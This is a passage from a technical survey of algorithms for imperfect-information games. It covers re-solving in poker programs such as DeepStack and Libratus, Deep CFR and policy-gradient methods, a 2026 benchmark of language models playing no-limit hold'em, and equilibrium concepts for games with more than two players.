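The last row replaces the values under the blueprint with the two sides' equilibrium values, $0.50 and −$0.50. In practice a program has only estimates of these. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* proves that if no estimate is off by more than Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that changes only the re-solved parts.

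An abstraction can give good estimates of expected winnings even when its strategies are poor. Brown and Sandholm solved the two-round version of hold'em, in which the second player wins 37 mbb/g in equilibrium. They also solved an abstraction 0.02% of the game's size. The abstraction's strategies fell short of equilibrium by 75 mbb/g in one seat and 58 in the other, but its estimate of the second player's expected winnings was 35 mbb/g, 2 below the true value.

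They then merged hands in two reduced poker games and re-solved the last betting round with every hand kept distinct:

| Exploitability (mbb/g) | No re-solving | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two betting rounds | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three betting rounds | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

In a smaller two-round game, unsafe re-solving beat the safe method by a factor of about four. Unsafe re-solving often works well, but it has no safeguard when it fails.

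The same technique removes the need to round bets. When the opponent bets an amount outside the abstraction, the program builds a new subgame that starts with that bet, and sets the opponent's stopping value for each hand to the best result available from the bets already in its strategy. It repeats this after each further bet of this kind, a method Brown and Sandholm call *nested* re-solving. In the game with the missing three-quarter bet, exploitability fell from 1,465 to 119 mbb/g.

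### DeepStack

DeepStack, built by a group mainly at the University of Alberta, keeps no strategy for the whole game. It re-solves at every decision, a method that Moravčík and colleagues call *continual re-solving*. It remembers only the two lists, and updates them as follows:

- After its own action, it takes the opponent's values for that action from the solution it has just computed, and multiplies its own reach probabilities by the probability of the action with each hand.
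- After a new public card, it takes the values computed for that card and removes the hands that contain it.
- After the opponent acts, it changes nothing. The most that a hand could win before the action is also a limit on what it can win after any particular action.

The third rule means that DeepStack never has to round the opponent's bet or guess what it means.

Early in a hand, the rest of the game is still too large to solve, so DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current betting round. A chess program can stop searching at some depth and use an estimate of each position's value. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors to show why a single number per position is not enough in games with hidden information. In this variant, wins and losses count double if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium,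 both players choose rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. If Player 1 moves first in secret, all three moves are worth zero against the equilibrium Player 2. A search that stops after Player 1's move and uses these values would rate every strategy equally, including always choosing rock.

Fixed counterfactual values become wrong when Player 1's strategy changes, because Player 2 would respond to the change. DeepStack therefore uses neural networks that output a counterfactual value for every hand of each player. Their inputs include both players' probabilities of holding each hand, the pot and the public cards. CFR changes these probabilities in every iteration, so DeepStack runs the network again each time.

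Moravčík and colleagues trained the main network on 10 million random situations after the turn card, each solved with 1,000 iterations of CFR+, which took over 175 core-years. They trained a second network on a million flop situations, and solving these with the help of the first network took half a GPU-year. During play, DeepStack used a hybrid of CFR and CFR+ that truncated the regret totals as regret matching+ does, but updated both players simultaneously and weighted iterations equally. It ran 1,000 iterations per decision, or 2,000 on the river, and left the early iterations out of the average.

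They prove that if the network's error is less than ε and each re-solve runs T iterations, exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The program that played does not meet the theorem's conditions, because its lookahead allowed only two or three bet sizes besides all-in. This restriction cut the lookahead from as many as 10¹⁷ decision points to about 10⁷, small enough to solve in under five seconds on one consumer graphics card. In 100 random river situations, a tree with only pot-sized and all-in bets was nine times smaller than one with nine bet sizes. Its values were off by 26 mbb/g, compared with 18 for the larger tree after the same number of iterations.

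### Filtering out luck

In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, and eleven finished. DeepStack won 492 mbb/g, but the margin of error was ±220 mbb/g.

Moravčík and colleagues reduced this margin with *AIVAT*, which works like the baselines in Monte Carlo CFR. Suppose that just before the river card, the program estimates that the hand will win $200 on average, and the card raises the estimate to $900. AIVAT subtracts the $700 increase from the result as luck. These corrections average zero over all possible cards, provided the $200 is the average of the estimates for those cards. The corrected result is therefore right on average even if the estimates are bad, although bad estimates remove less luck. AIVAT also corrects for the program's own random choices, since their probabilities are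 known, but it cannot do this for the human's choices.

The corrected result was 486 ± 40 mbb/g. Getting a margin of error that small without the correction would have taken about 30 times as many hands. DeepStack beat all eleven players who finished, ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The other player lost 70 ± 119 mbb/g.

Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in two-player poker. DeepStack also did not play the leading programs of the time. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues rebuilt it in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020) and found that it lost to Slumbot. Their improved version, Supremus, beat Slumbot by a wide margin, so the design was sound but the original networks were probably not accurate enough.

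### Libratus

Libratus, from Brown and Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, did much more of its computation in advance. Its blueprint covered the whole game, with many bet sizes and no merging of hands in the first two rounds. It merged 55 million card combinations on the turn into 2.5 million groups, and 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million. Brown and Sandholm solved this abstraction with external-sampling Monte Carlo CFR. In about the last half of the run, the program usually skipped actions with very negative regret, which made it three times as fast.

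Libratus followed the blueprint and rounded the opponent's bets before the flop and on the flop. From the turn on, it re-solved the rest of the hand with CFR+, keeping every hand distinct, and did this again after each opposing bet. The first re-solve on the turn was unsafe, which requires less stored information, and all later ones were safe. Libratus also shifted its bet sizes by a random 0 to 8% from hand to hand, so that opponents had to keep adapting.

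The third component filled gaps in the blueprint overnight. Each day, the program picked three first-round bet sizes that the humans used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. By morning it had computed near-equilibrium responses to them. These responses work against any opponent and were not based on a model of the humans' weaknesses.

Matches against Baby Tartanian8, the best program of 2016, show how much re-solving contributed:

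| Version of Libratus | Result (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with unlikely actions removed | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested re-solving, only the opponent's known bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| Nested re-solving as used against humans | 63 ± 28 |

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the two-player game, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, who split $200,000 in prize money based on their results. It won 147 mbb/g and beat each of them individually. The organisers reduced the effect of luck by dealing mirrored hands, so one human held the cards that Libratus held against another. Treating the hands as independent, Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/g.

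The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess* reports that developing Libratus's strategy took around 15 million core-hours, while the centre's *PSC System Powers Libratus, and More* gives 19 million. Either figure is about twice what Cepheus used. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that the match used about 600 of a supercomputer's 846 nodes. Play itself needed 50, so the overnight repairs to the strategy presumably used most of the rest.

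| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Computed in advance | networks that estimate values | strategy for the whole game |
| Processor time in advance | about 1.5 million core-hours, plus half a GPU-year | 15 to 19 million core-hours |
| CFR variant during play | hybrid of CFR and CFR+ | CFR+ |
| Hardware during play | one graphics card | 50 supercomputer nodes |
| Opponents | 33 professionals | four specialists |
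| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Win rate (mbb/g) | 486 | 147 |
| 95% margin of error (mbb/g) | 40 | about 80 |

Brown and colleagues later reduced the computation by using depth limits differently. When the search reaches its depth limit, the opponent chooses among a few strategies for the rest of the hand, such as the blueprint or a version of it that folds more often. The opponent makes this choice separately at each information set, so ten options at each of 100 information sets give 10¹⁰⁰ possible strategies. They prove that, with enough options, the solution is part of an equilibrium of the full game. Their program ran on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory and beat two earlier leading programs.

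### Winning matches and being hard to exploit

None of these results measures how far the programs are from equilibrium. Match results were a poor guide to exploitability in limit hold'em, and the same holds in the no-limit game. Slumbot and Act1 finished within 20 mbb/g of each other head to head, but LBR's best win rates against them differed by more than 700 mbb/g.

LBR lost to DeepStack by at least 350 mbb/g in every setting that Moravčík and colleagues tried. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the gross flaws of earlier programs. But LBR assumes that all betting stops after its next action, so a cleverer opponent might still find a weakness, and LBR's losses place no upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability.

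No program for full no-limit hold'em has a certified exploitability like Cepheus's 0.986 mbb/g, and the theorems do not provide one. DeepStack's bound depends on its network's error, which nobody can measure across the whole game, and the bound does not hold anyway because DeepStack considers only some bet sizes. The 2Δ bound for Libratus is relative to the best strategy that shares its blueprint in the early rounds, and nobody knows how exploitable that strategy is. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability only in reduced games.

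### ReBeL and Student of Games

DeepStack learned from random situations, many of which would never occur in sensible play. ReBeL, which Brown, Bakhtin, Lerer and Gong published in 2020, learns from situations that arise when it plays itself. It treats the public cards and bets, and both players' probabilities of holding each hand, as a single position called a *public belief state*. It uses CFR to solve a depth-limited game from that position, trains its value network on the result, and moves on to one of the positions at the depth limit.

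During play, ReBeL omits the opponent's added choice. It stops CFR after a random number of iterations, plays the strategy from that iteration, and assumes that both players followed that iteration's strategies. Against an opponent who does not know which iteration ReBeL chose, this amounts to playing the average strategy. Brown and co-authors prove that this gives an approximate equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, with an error that shrinks as the network improves and the number of iterations grows. In no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim by 165 mbb/g over 7,500 hands (standard error 69) and Slumbot by 45 mbb/g (standard error 5).

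Student of Games, published in 2023 by a group that included several of DeepStack's creators, extends the approach to games without hidden information. It starts with a small tree and alternates between running CFR iterations and adding positions that the current strategies are likely to reach, so it can search deeply in Go and broadly in poker. Its play provably approaches equilibrium as the network's errors shrink and the computation grows. It beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/g and LBR by 434 mbb/g. It also played chess and Go at a high level, though less well than the specialised AlphaZero, and beat the best program at the hidden-movement board game Scotland Yard.

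### Desktop solvers and Fog of War chess

Libratus needed a supercomputer to re-solve hands in time, but much smaller machines can now do this. The desktop solver in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* runs discounted CFR on depth-limited trees with over a billion histories. It evaluates the positions at the depth limit on a GPU while the CPU handles the rest of the iteration. With its special features switched off, the solver reached about one-seventh the exploitability of the open-source solver PokerRL in the same time on a river subgame. Li and Huang, who developed the solver, report tests of its speed but no matches.

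All the methods so far depend on what the players know in common. In hold'em, both players see the same bets and public cards, so each can list the other's possible hands, of which there are at most 1,326. In Fog of War chess, each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, so neither knows exactly what the other has seen. The number of positions a solver would have to include can become enormous.

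Obscuro, the program in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), instead starts from a sample of the positions consistent with its observations. It builds a game tree around them and expands the tree while solving it with alternating predictive CFR+, which still lacks a general convergence guarantee. Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human player.

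### The newest tests at no-limit hold'em

Slumbot, which uses a precomputed strategy and no re-solving, won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018 and remains a common opponent for new programs. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) describes a program that learns a probability distribution over all possible bets by playing itself, without CFR or a fixed list of bet sizes. After four days of training, it scored 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/g against Slumbot over 900,000 hands, which is consistent with a tie.

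*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger opponent, a program from the poker training company GTO Wizard that combines real-time solving with neural networks. In 2022 the program beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. In a test published in March 2026, general-purpose language models each played 5,000 hands against it without tools, and AIVAT corrected the results for luck.

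| Player | Result (mbb/g, ± one standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −160 ± 30 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −178 ± 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 |
| Grok 4 | −600 ± 151 |
| Folding whenever possible | −646 ± 33 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 |

GPT-4, from 2023, lost more than it would have by folding every hand. GPT-5.3 lost at about the same rate as Slumbot did in 2022 and the four specialists did against Libratus, though the opponents and conditions differ too much for an exact ranking. Even GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as suited. Its developers and their competitors have released stronger models since, and *PokerSkill* (2026) reports expert-level play by language models without extra training or a solver.

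A match against a near-equilibrium program reveals only some mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an equilibrium opponent, yet loses every round to anyone who notices. GTO Wizard's program does not adapt to its opponent, so it punishes actions that are bad in themselves but not good actions chosen too often or too predictably. For example, when GPT-5.3 faced a raise before the flop, it re-raised with only its very best hands and called with almost all the others. Provost and colleagues therefore expect language models to be highly exploitable, though the benchmark does not measure by how much.

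## Neural networks in place of regret tables

DeepStack and ReBeL use neural networks to estimate values at the edge of a search, but inside the search CFR still runs on tables. In *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018) replaced these tables with a neural network. Their method, Deep CFR, trains the network to predict the regret for each action from the player's cards and the betting so far. They tested it mainly on flop hold'em, which is limit hold'em without the turn and the river. That game has over a billion information sets, and the network has 98,948 parameters. With Deep CFR, researchers don't have to choose beforehand which hands to merge, which ideally requires knowing how the hands play in equilibrium.

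### Deep CFR step by step

Deep CFR updates the players in turn. Each update has three steps:

1. The program makes K passes with external sampling, so it tries all of the updating player's actions and samples everything else. At every decision, it gets the strategy by applying regret matching to the network's predictions.
2. At each of the updating player's decisions, it stores the information set, the sampled regrets and the iteration number t in a memory.
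3. It trains a new network, starting from random weights, to predict the stored regrets. Training minimises the squared error, with weight t on samples from iteration t, as in linear CFR.

In flop hold'em, K was 10,000 and each memory held up to 40 million samples. Once a memory is full, the program uses *reservoir sampling*, which gives every sample drawn so far the same chance of being in the memory.

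The prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean of the samples. At an information set, the network's output for an action therefore approximates the total sampled regret divided by the number of visits. The number of visits is the same for every action, so it cancels when regret matching converts the regrets to probabilities.

The division also makes the regrets easier to learn. Over the passes that reach I, the sampled regret averages rₜ(I, a)/π₋ᵢ(I). This average is the action's *advantage*, which is how much more the action earns than the current strategy once the hand has reached I. In the earlier Kuhn poker example, the eight sampled regrets for betting the queen average 3/8, whereas the counterfactual regret is 1/8, because Player 1 holds the queen in a third of deals. Counterfactual regrets on the river can be millions of times smaller than those before the flop, so they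 would barely affect a network's training. Advantages are of similar size throughout the game. Iterations in which the opponent often leads to I contribute more samples, which preserves the weight π₋ᵢ(I).

A second memory collects data for the average strategy. During one player's passes, the program stores the other player's current strategy at each of that player's decisions. It samples that player's actions from the same strategy, so each strategy enters the memory in proportion to that player's own reach probability, as the average requires. After the last iteration, a second network learns the average strategy from this memory.

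Single Deep CFR leaves out the second network and keeps the regret networks from every iteration. At the start of each hand, it picks one of these networks at random and uses it for the whole hand. This reproduces the average strategy exactly, because the average weights each iteration's strategy at a decision by how likely that strategy is to reach it, and playing whole hands with one network gives the same weighting.

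### How prediction errors enter the bound

The regret-matching proof shows the effect of an inaccurate network. Suppose the strategy comes from estimated totals R̂ₜ instead of the true totals Rₜ. The next regrets are then at right angles to R̂ₜ⁺, so

Rₜ⁺ · rₜ₊₁ = (Rₜ⁺ − R̂ₜ⁺) · rₜ₊₁ ≤ ‖Rₜ − R̂ₜ‖ × Δ√|A|

If the network's error is ε per iteration, the totals are off by εt after t iterations. Adding up as before gives an average regret of at most

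√( |A|Δ²/T + √|A| Δε )

Only the first term shrinks as T grows, so with two actions and an error of 1% of Δ, the bound never falls below about 12% of Δ.

For the whole game, Brown and colleagues prove that average regret ends up below 4|Iᵢ|√(|A|Δε) with high probability. They define ε using squared error, but their proof replaces a squared error with an unsquared one, so ε is best read as a typical prediction error. The factor |Iᵢ| makes the bound too loose to be useful for predicting regret. In flop hold'em, the bound guarantees an average regret below Δ only if ε is less than 10⁻¹⁹Δ. The proof also assumes that the memories never fill up, and it does not cover the linear weights.

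Experiments in flop hold'em fit the division into two terms. Exploitability fell more slowly with fewer passes per iteration but reached the same level, while fewer training steps per network left the speed unchanged but made exploitability level off higher.

### Deep CFR in hold'em

In flop hold'em, Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 18.5 mbb/g, averaged over the two seats (half the published total). Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP), an earlier method that trains networks to imitate fictitious play, reached 23.5. Deep CFR was about as exploitable as an abstraction with 3.6 million groups of decisions. Deep CFR needed far fewer samples than a table covering every decision, but spent most of its running time training networks.

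Deep CFR trains a new network from scratch in each iteration. Fine-tuning one network throughout instead raised the final exploitability by about 50%. When every predicted regret is negative, Deep CFR plays the action with the highest prediction, which the regret-matching proof allows. Playing uniformly in that case also raised the final exploitability by about 50%.

In full limit hold'em, Brown and colleagues measured only match results. The opponents included strategies that sampled linear CFR had computed for abstractions of three sizes. These are the results in mbb/g, each accurate to about 2:

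| | Against NFSP | 3.3 million groups | 33 million groups | 330 million groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CFR | +43 | +6 | −6 | −11 |
| NFSP | | −40 | −49 | −55 |

A loss of 11 mbb/g does not show that Deep CFR was close to equilibrium, because programs that lost about as little to Cepheus were still highly exploitable.

### Learning from complete hands

External sampling tries each action from the same position with the same hidden cards, so it needs a simulator that can restart from any point. A *model-free* method learns only from hands played from start to finish, so it has to use outcome sampling, which is much noisier. Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020) found in *DREAM* that Single Deep CFR performs poorly with outcome sampling.

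DREAM reduces the noise with a learned baseline. An extra network estimates the value of each action from everything either player knows. It learns to predict the payoff if the hand ends, and otherwise the average predicted value at the next decision under the current strategies. The program uses this network only during training, so the strategy never depends on the opponent's cards. DREAM has no baselines for the deal, because they would require knowing the probabilities of the cards. Steinberger and colleagues report that DREAM beat earlier model-free methods in Leduc hold'em and flop hold'em and was competitive with methods that use a simulator.

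DREAM still has to correct for the updating player's random exploration, so it weights each sample by one over the probability of that player's sampled actions. A decision that the player reaches through three actions, each sampled with probability 0.1, gets a weight of 1,000. *ESCHER* (2022), by McAleer, Farina, Lanctot and Sandholm, avoids this weighting. It trains a network to estimate the value of each history and uses those estimates to compute the regret as the value of the action minus the value of the position.

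This works because the updating player's actions come from the same sampling strategy in every iteration. The program visits I with a probability of π₋ᵢ(I) times a constant, so the accumulated estimates are proportional to the counterfactual regrets, and regret matching cancels the constant. If the values are exact, total regret grows as √T with high probability, and an extended bound accounts for errors in the values. These errors do more harm than errors in DREAM's baseline, which only add noise, because ESCHER computes its regrets directly from the values. It therefore has to retrain its value network on fresh hands in every iteration.

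### Discounting and prediction with networks

Deep CFR can imitate linear CFR by weighting its samples, but it cannot imitate CFR+ this way. Resetting negative totals to zero depends on the running total after each iteration, and the memory contains only separate samples. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, train each new network on the output of the previous one. For every sampled decision, the target is

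dₜ × max(previous network's total, 0) + new sampled advantage

where dₜ is the DCFR discount for positive totals. The memory of advantages can then start empty in each iteration. A predictive version trains another network on the latest advantages alone and adds its output as the guess. Both versions use outcome sampling and a baseline network like DREAM's.

Unlike CFR's totals, these add up advantages without the weight π₋ᵢ(I). Suppose an action has an advantage of +1 in one iteration, when the opponent's play leads to I with probability 0.9, and −2 in the next, when that probability is 0.1. CFR's total is 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7, whereas the unweighted sum is −1. Xu and colleagues prove that each sample is correct on average but give no convergence bound for the method as a whole.

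Experiments compared the two versions with DREAM, outcome-sampled Deep CFR, NFSP and two older policy-gradient methods. They used Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and two sizes each of liar's dice, Goofspiel and Battleship, with ten million hands per run. The new versions reduced exploitability fastest in most of these games. Removing the discounting, the baseline or the switch to advantages made exploitability fall more slowly.

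Flop hold'em was the only large game. There, the four CFR methods each played 20,000 hands against five programs that follow fixed rules:

| Method | Average result (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Deep CFR with outcome sampling | −78 ± 14 |
| DREAM | −20 ± 31 |
| Discounted version | +116 ± 12 |
| Discounted and predictive version | +113 ± 9 |

An equilibrium strategy would at least break even over both seats, so outcome-sampled Deep CFR was exploitable for roughly 78 mbb/g or more, compared with 18.5 mbb/g for the original with external sampling. The new versions beat simple programs, but those wins do not measure how exploitable they are.

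### Policy gradients without counterfactual regret

*Policy-gradient* methods train a network that outputs the strategy itself. The program plays against itself and raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. It judges an action by its average payoff from the current position, without counterfactual weights or a record of past regrets. Plain self-play of this kind can cycle forever, as in rock-paper-scissors.

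*Magnetic mirror descent* (MMD), which Sokota and co-authors published in 2023, adds a reward for staying close to a reference strategy. If the reference is uniform and q(a) is the average payoff of action a, the update in its exact form is

σₜ₊₁(a) proportional to [ σₜ(a) exp(ηq(a)) ]^(1/(1 + αη))

With α = 0, this is a step of Hedge. With α > 0, the power pulls the strategy towards equal probabilities. If two actions have equal payoffs and αη = 1, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 2/3 and 1/3. This pull damps the cycles, so the latest strategy can be used without averaging, but the strategies then converge to a point slightly away from the true equilibrium. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that the best iterate of a policy-gradient method in self-play converges to such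 a shifted equilibrium in game trees.

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard method for single-player problems, similarly limits the size of each step and adds a bonus for randomness. Researchers had mostly used it as a weak baseline. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suspected that its poor results came from poor tuning. The best bonuses in their tests were between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas popular software libraries set them between 0 and 0.01.

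### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Rudolph and co-authors wrote code that computes exact exploitability for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets. The games were a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe or Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They tried 50 settings of each of seven methods in every game, then reran the best five settings with ten new random seeds. This took about 7,000 runs of ten million steps each.

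MMD, PPO and a relative of PPO performed about equally well and better than the other methods, though NFSP sometimes matched them. ESCHER, the only CFR method tested, was uncompetitive in all five games. The test is not conclusive about CFR with networks, because it left out Deep CFR and DREAM and predated the discounted versions. Xu and co-authors left out PPO, MMD and ESCHER. Rudolph and co-authors also note that four of their games are similar and that all the methods were still improving at ten million steps.

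Tabular CFR was far more accurate in the same games. The MMD figures are estimates from the reproduction that Rudolph and colleagues ran to check their code, and the CFR and DCFR figures come from 512 full passes. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Game | MMD | CFR | DCFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.14 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |

The computing budgets differ greatly, since each full pass covers about 20 to 30 billion states. Still, tabular CFR is the best choice if the rules are known and the tables fit in memory.

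There are also alternatives to neural networks when the rules are known but the regret tables do not fit in memory. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that stores regrets for a small set of shared strategies and describes each hand in advance as a weighted mixture of them. In a poker game, exploitability fell faster with this method than with hand-grouping methods that used the same memory, including the one used in Libratus. Fu, Liu and colleagues argue that Deep CFR and similar methods are less efficient here because they have to learn which hands are alike while learning to play them.

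VRPO, a policy-gradient method, has the best measured results in 2026 for model-free learning in games with millions of information sets. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, traced much of the noise in PPO to the players' own randomness. PPO judges an action partly by how the estimated value changes over the rest of the hand. In equilibrium, players mix actions that can have different values in a particular deal, so the estimate jumps with each random choice even if the value network is perfect. VRPO cancels the jump by subtracting the value of the action drawn. In three of the games that Rudolph and co-authors used, it lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned PPO and MMD, using about 5% more computation. VRPO has no convergence theorem, and the test included no CFR method.

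VRPO also learned no-limit hold'em in 63 hours on four graphics cards. Without searching during play, it beat Slumbot by 33 ± 19 mbb/g over a million hands, a margin Fan and Farina do not consider decisive. That margin is between those of Student of Games and ReBeL, which both search during play. GTO Wizard's program, which also searches, beat Slumbot by far more.

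## Games with more than two players

The most common form of no-limit hold'em has six players. CFR still keeps each player's regret low in this game, because its regret bounds hold whatever the other players do. But low regret no longer implies that the average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium.

### Where the equilibrium proof fails

The two-player proof relies on the mean of u(x, yₜ) over the iterations being equal to u(x, ȳ), which holds because the payoff is linear in the opponent's strategy. With two opponents, the mean of Player 1's payoff u₁(x, yₜ, zₜ) can differ from u₁(x, ȳ, z̄), because it also depends on which of the opponents' actions occur together.

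In a three-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies may not form an equilibrium even if no player has any regret. Suppose Players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails, and Player 1 either stays out, in which case everyone gets 0, or bets that their choices will differ. The bet wins 2 if they differ and loses 1 if they match, and Players 2 and 3 split the opposite amount equally. Suppose also that Player 1 always stays out, while Players 2 and 3 both choose heads in odd iterations and tails in even ones. Player 1 has no regret because the bet would have lost every time, and Players 2 and 3 have none because they get 0 whatever they choose. The average strategies of Players 2 and 3 are each half heads and half tails. If they play these independently, the bet earns ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½ on average, so Player 1 would do better by betting than by staying out.

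With two players and payoffs that do not add up to zero, the replacement is valid but the earnings no longer cancel. Adding the two regret equations gives

total gain from deviating = (R₁ + R₂)/T + [mean joint earnings − joint earnings of (x̄, ȳ)]

In a zero-sum game, both terms in the bracket are zero. *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games* (Celli, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which they are not. Each player chooses L or R and earns 1, except that a player who chooses R against L gets 0. If both players alternate between L and R together, each earns 1 every round and has zero regret. If they instead play their average strategies, each earns only 3/4 on average, and either could get 1 by always choosing L. The bracket is 2 − 3/2 = 1/2, the sum of the two players' possible gains of 1/4.

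Regret minimisation still approximates an equilibrium in two-player games that are close to zero-sum. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) proves that if the sum of the two payoffs never exceeds δ in absolute value and both average regrets are at most ε, the average strategies form a 2(ε + δ)-equilibrium. This result covers "tilted" poker games, which pay the winner a bonus. In a two-round version of hold'em with a 7% bonus, the theorem only bounds the error at 1,120 mbb/g, but CFR came much closer to equilibrium.

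Even an exact equilibrium is less useful with more than two players, because players who each compute one independently may not be in equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which three players each pick a point on a ring and want to be far from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes one independently and takes their own point from it, the three points will probably not be evenly spaced. Finding an equilibrium in a three-player zero-sum game is also at least as hard as finding one in a general two-player game, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. This is because any two-player game can be made into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player whose payoff offsets the total of the other two.

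### Coarse correlated equilibrium

For any number of players and any payoffs, low regret still guarantees that the players' joint play is close to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a distribution over joint strategies in which no player can gain, on average, by committing to a fixed strategy before the draw while the others follow it. Suppose one of the T iterations is picked at random and everyone uses their strategy from that iteration. Each player's expected payoff is then their mean payoff over the run, and no fixed strategy could have raised it by more than their average regret, Rᵢ/T. If every average regret is at most ε, the joint play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of ε.

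A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' draws are independent. Gibson shows how weak the general condition is with a game in which only the row player's payoff matters:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the draw is (A, a) half the time, and (B, b) and (C, b) a quarter of the time each. The row player earns 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4 on average. Always playing A would earn 1/2, B would earn 1 and C would earn 0, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. C is worse than B against both columns, so no Nash equilibrium uses it, but this distribution uses it a quarter of the time.

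CFR does not output the joint distribution, because it stores only each player's average strategy. Celli and colleagues describe two ways to recover it. *CFR-S* draws one complete plan per player in each iteration and records the combination. *CFR-Jr* converts each iteration's strategies into a short list of plans, at most as many per player as the game has leaves, and averages the resulting joint distributions. In three-player Kuhn poker with six cards, CFR-Jr reached a coarse correlated equilibrium to within 0.5% of the payoff range in 13 seconds, while CFR-S took over nine hours.

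A program playing against strangers cannot use such a joint distribution, because its opponents' strategies are not drawn together with its own. It can only play its own marginal strategy. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, point out that even if all players independently play their marginal strategies from the same equilibrium, the result may not be an equilibrium.

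### Regret conditional on the last action

In a *correlated equilibrium*, each player sees their own part of the draw before deciding whether to follow it, and still cannot gain by deviating. In Gibson's game, a row player told to play C would gain by switching to B, so the distribution above is not a correlated equilibrium.

The main procedure of Hart and Mas-Colell reaches this stronger kind of equilibrium by tracking a regret for each pair of actions. For actions j and k, it is how much more the player would have earned per round by playing k every time they actually played j:

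Dₜ(j, k) = (1/t) Σ over rounds in which the player chose j of [u(k) − u(j)]

In Gibson's game, replacing C with B gains 1 in a quarter of the rounds, so D(C, B) = 1/4. The ordinary average regret for B is 1 − 5/4 = −1/4, so the mistake does not show up as positive regret.

A player who chose j in the last round switches to each k with probability Dₜ⁺(j, k)/μ and otherwise repeats j. The constant μ is large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating j. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if all players do this, the frequencies of joint play approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. The frequencies need not converge to a single equilibrium. They either converge to a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises or keep leaving the set, by ever smaller distances.

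Players must have some chance of repeating their last action for play to approach a correlated equilibrium. Suppose two players earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise, and they start with A and B. Each would have earned 1 by choosing the other action. If every player with a positive regret had to switch, they would move to B and A, then back to A and B, and never earn anything. This play is not close to a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to choose A would know that the other was about to choose B, and would do better to choose B too. With μ = 3, each player switches with probability 1/3 after the first round. The chance that exactly one of them switches, so that they match, is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

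The procedure assumes the other players also learn in a simple way, and an opponent who knew the procedure could keep a player's regrets positive. Hart and Mas-Colell give a second version that is safe against any opponent. The player uses the probabilities that the switching rule would leave unchanged, which requires solving a system of linear equations in every round.

### Removing bad actions

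Gibson found a guarantee about the strategies themselves for *strictly dominated* actions, those that some alternative beats whatever the other players do. In the game above, C earns at least 1 less than B in every round. Regret matching keeps the regret for B below Δ√(|A|T) = 3√(3T), so the regret for C is at most 3√(3T) − T, which is negative after 27 rounds. From then on, regret matching does not play C as long as some other regret is positive. Once such actions are no longer played, others may become dominated, and the same argument applies to them.

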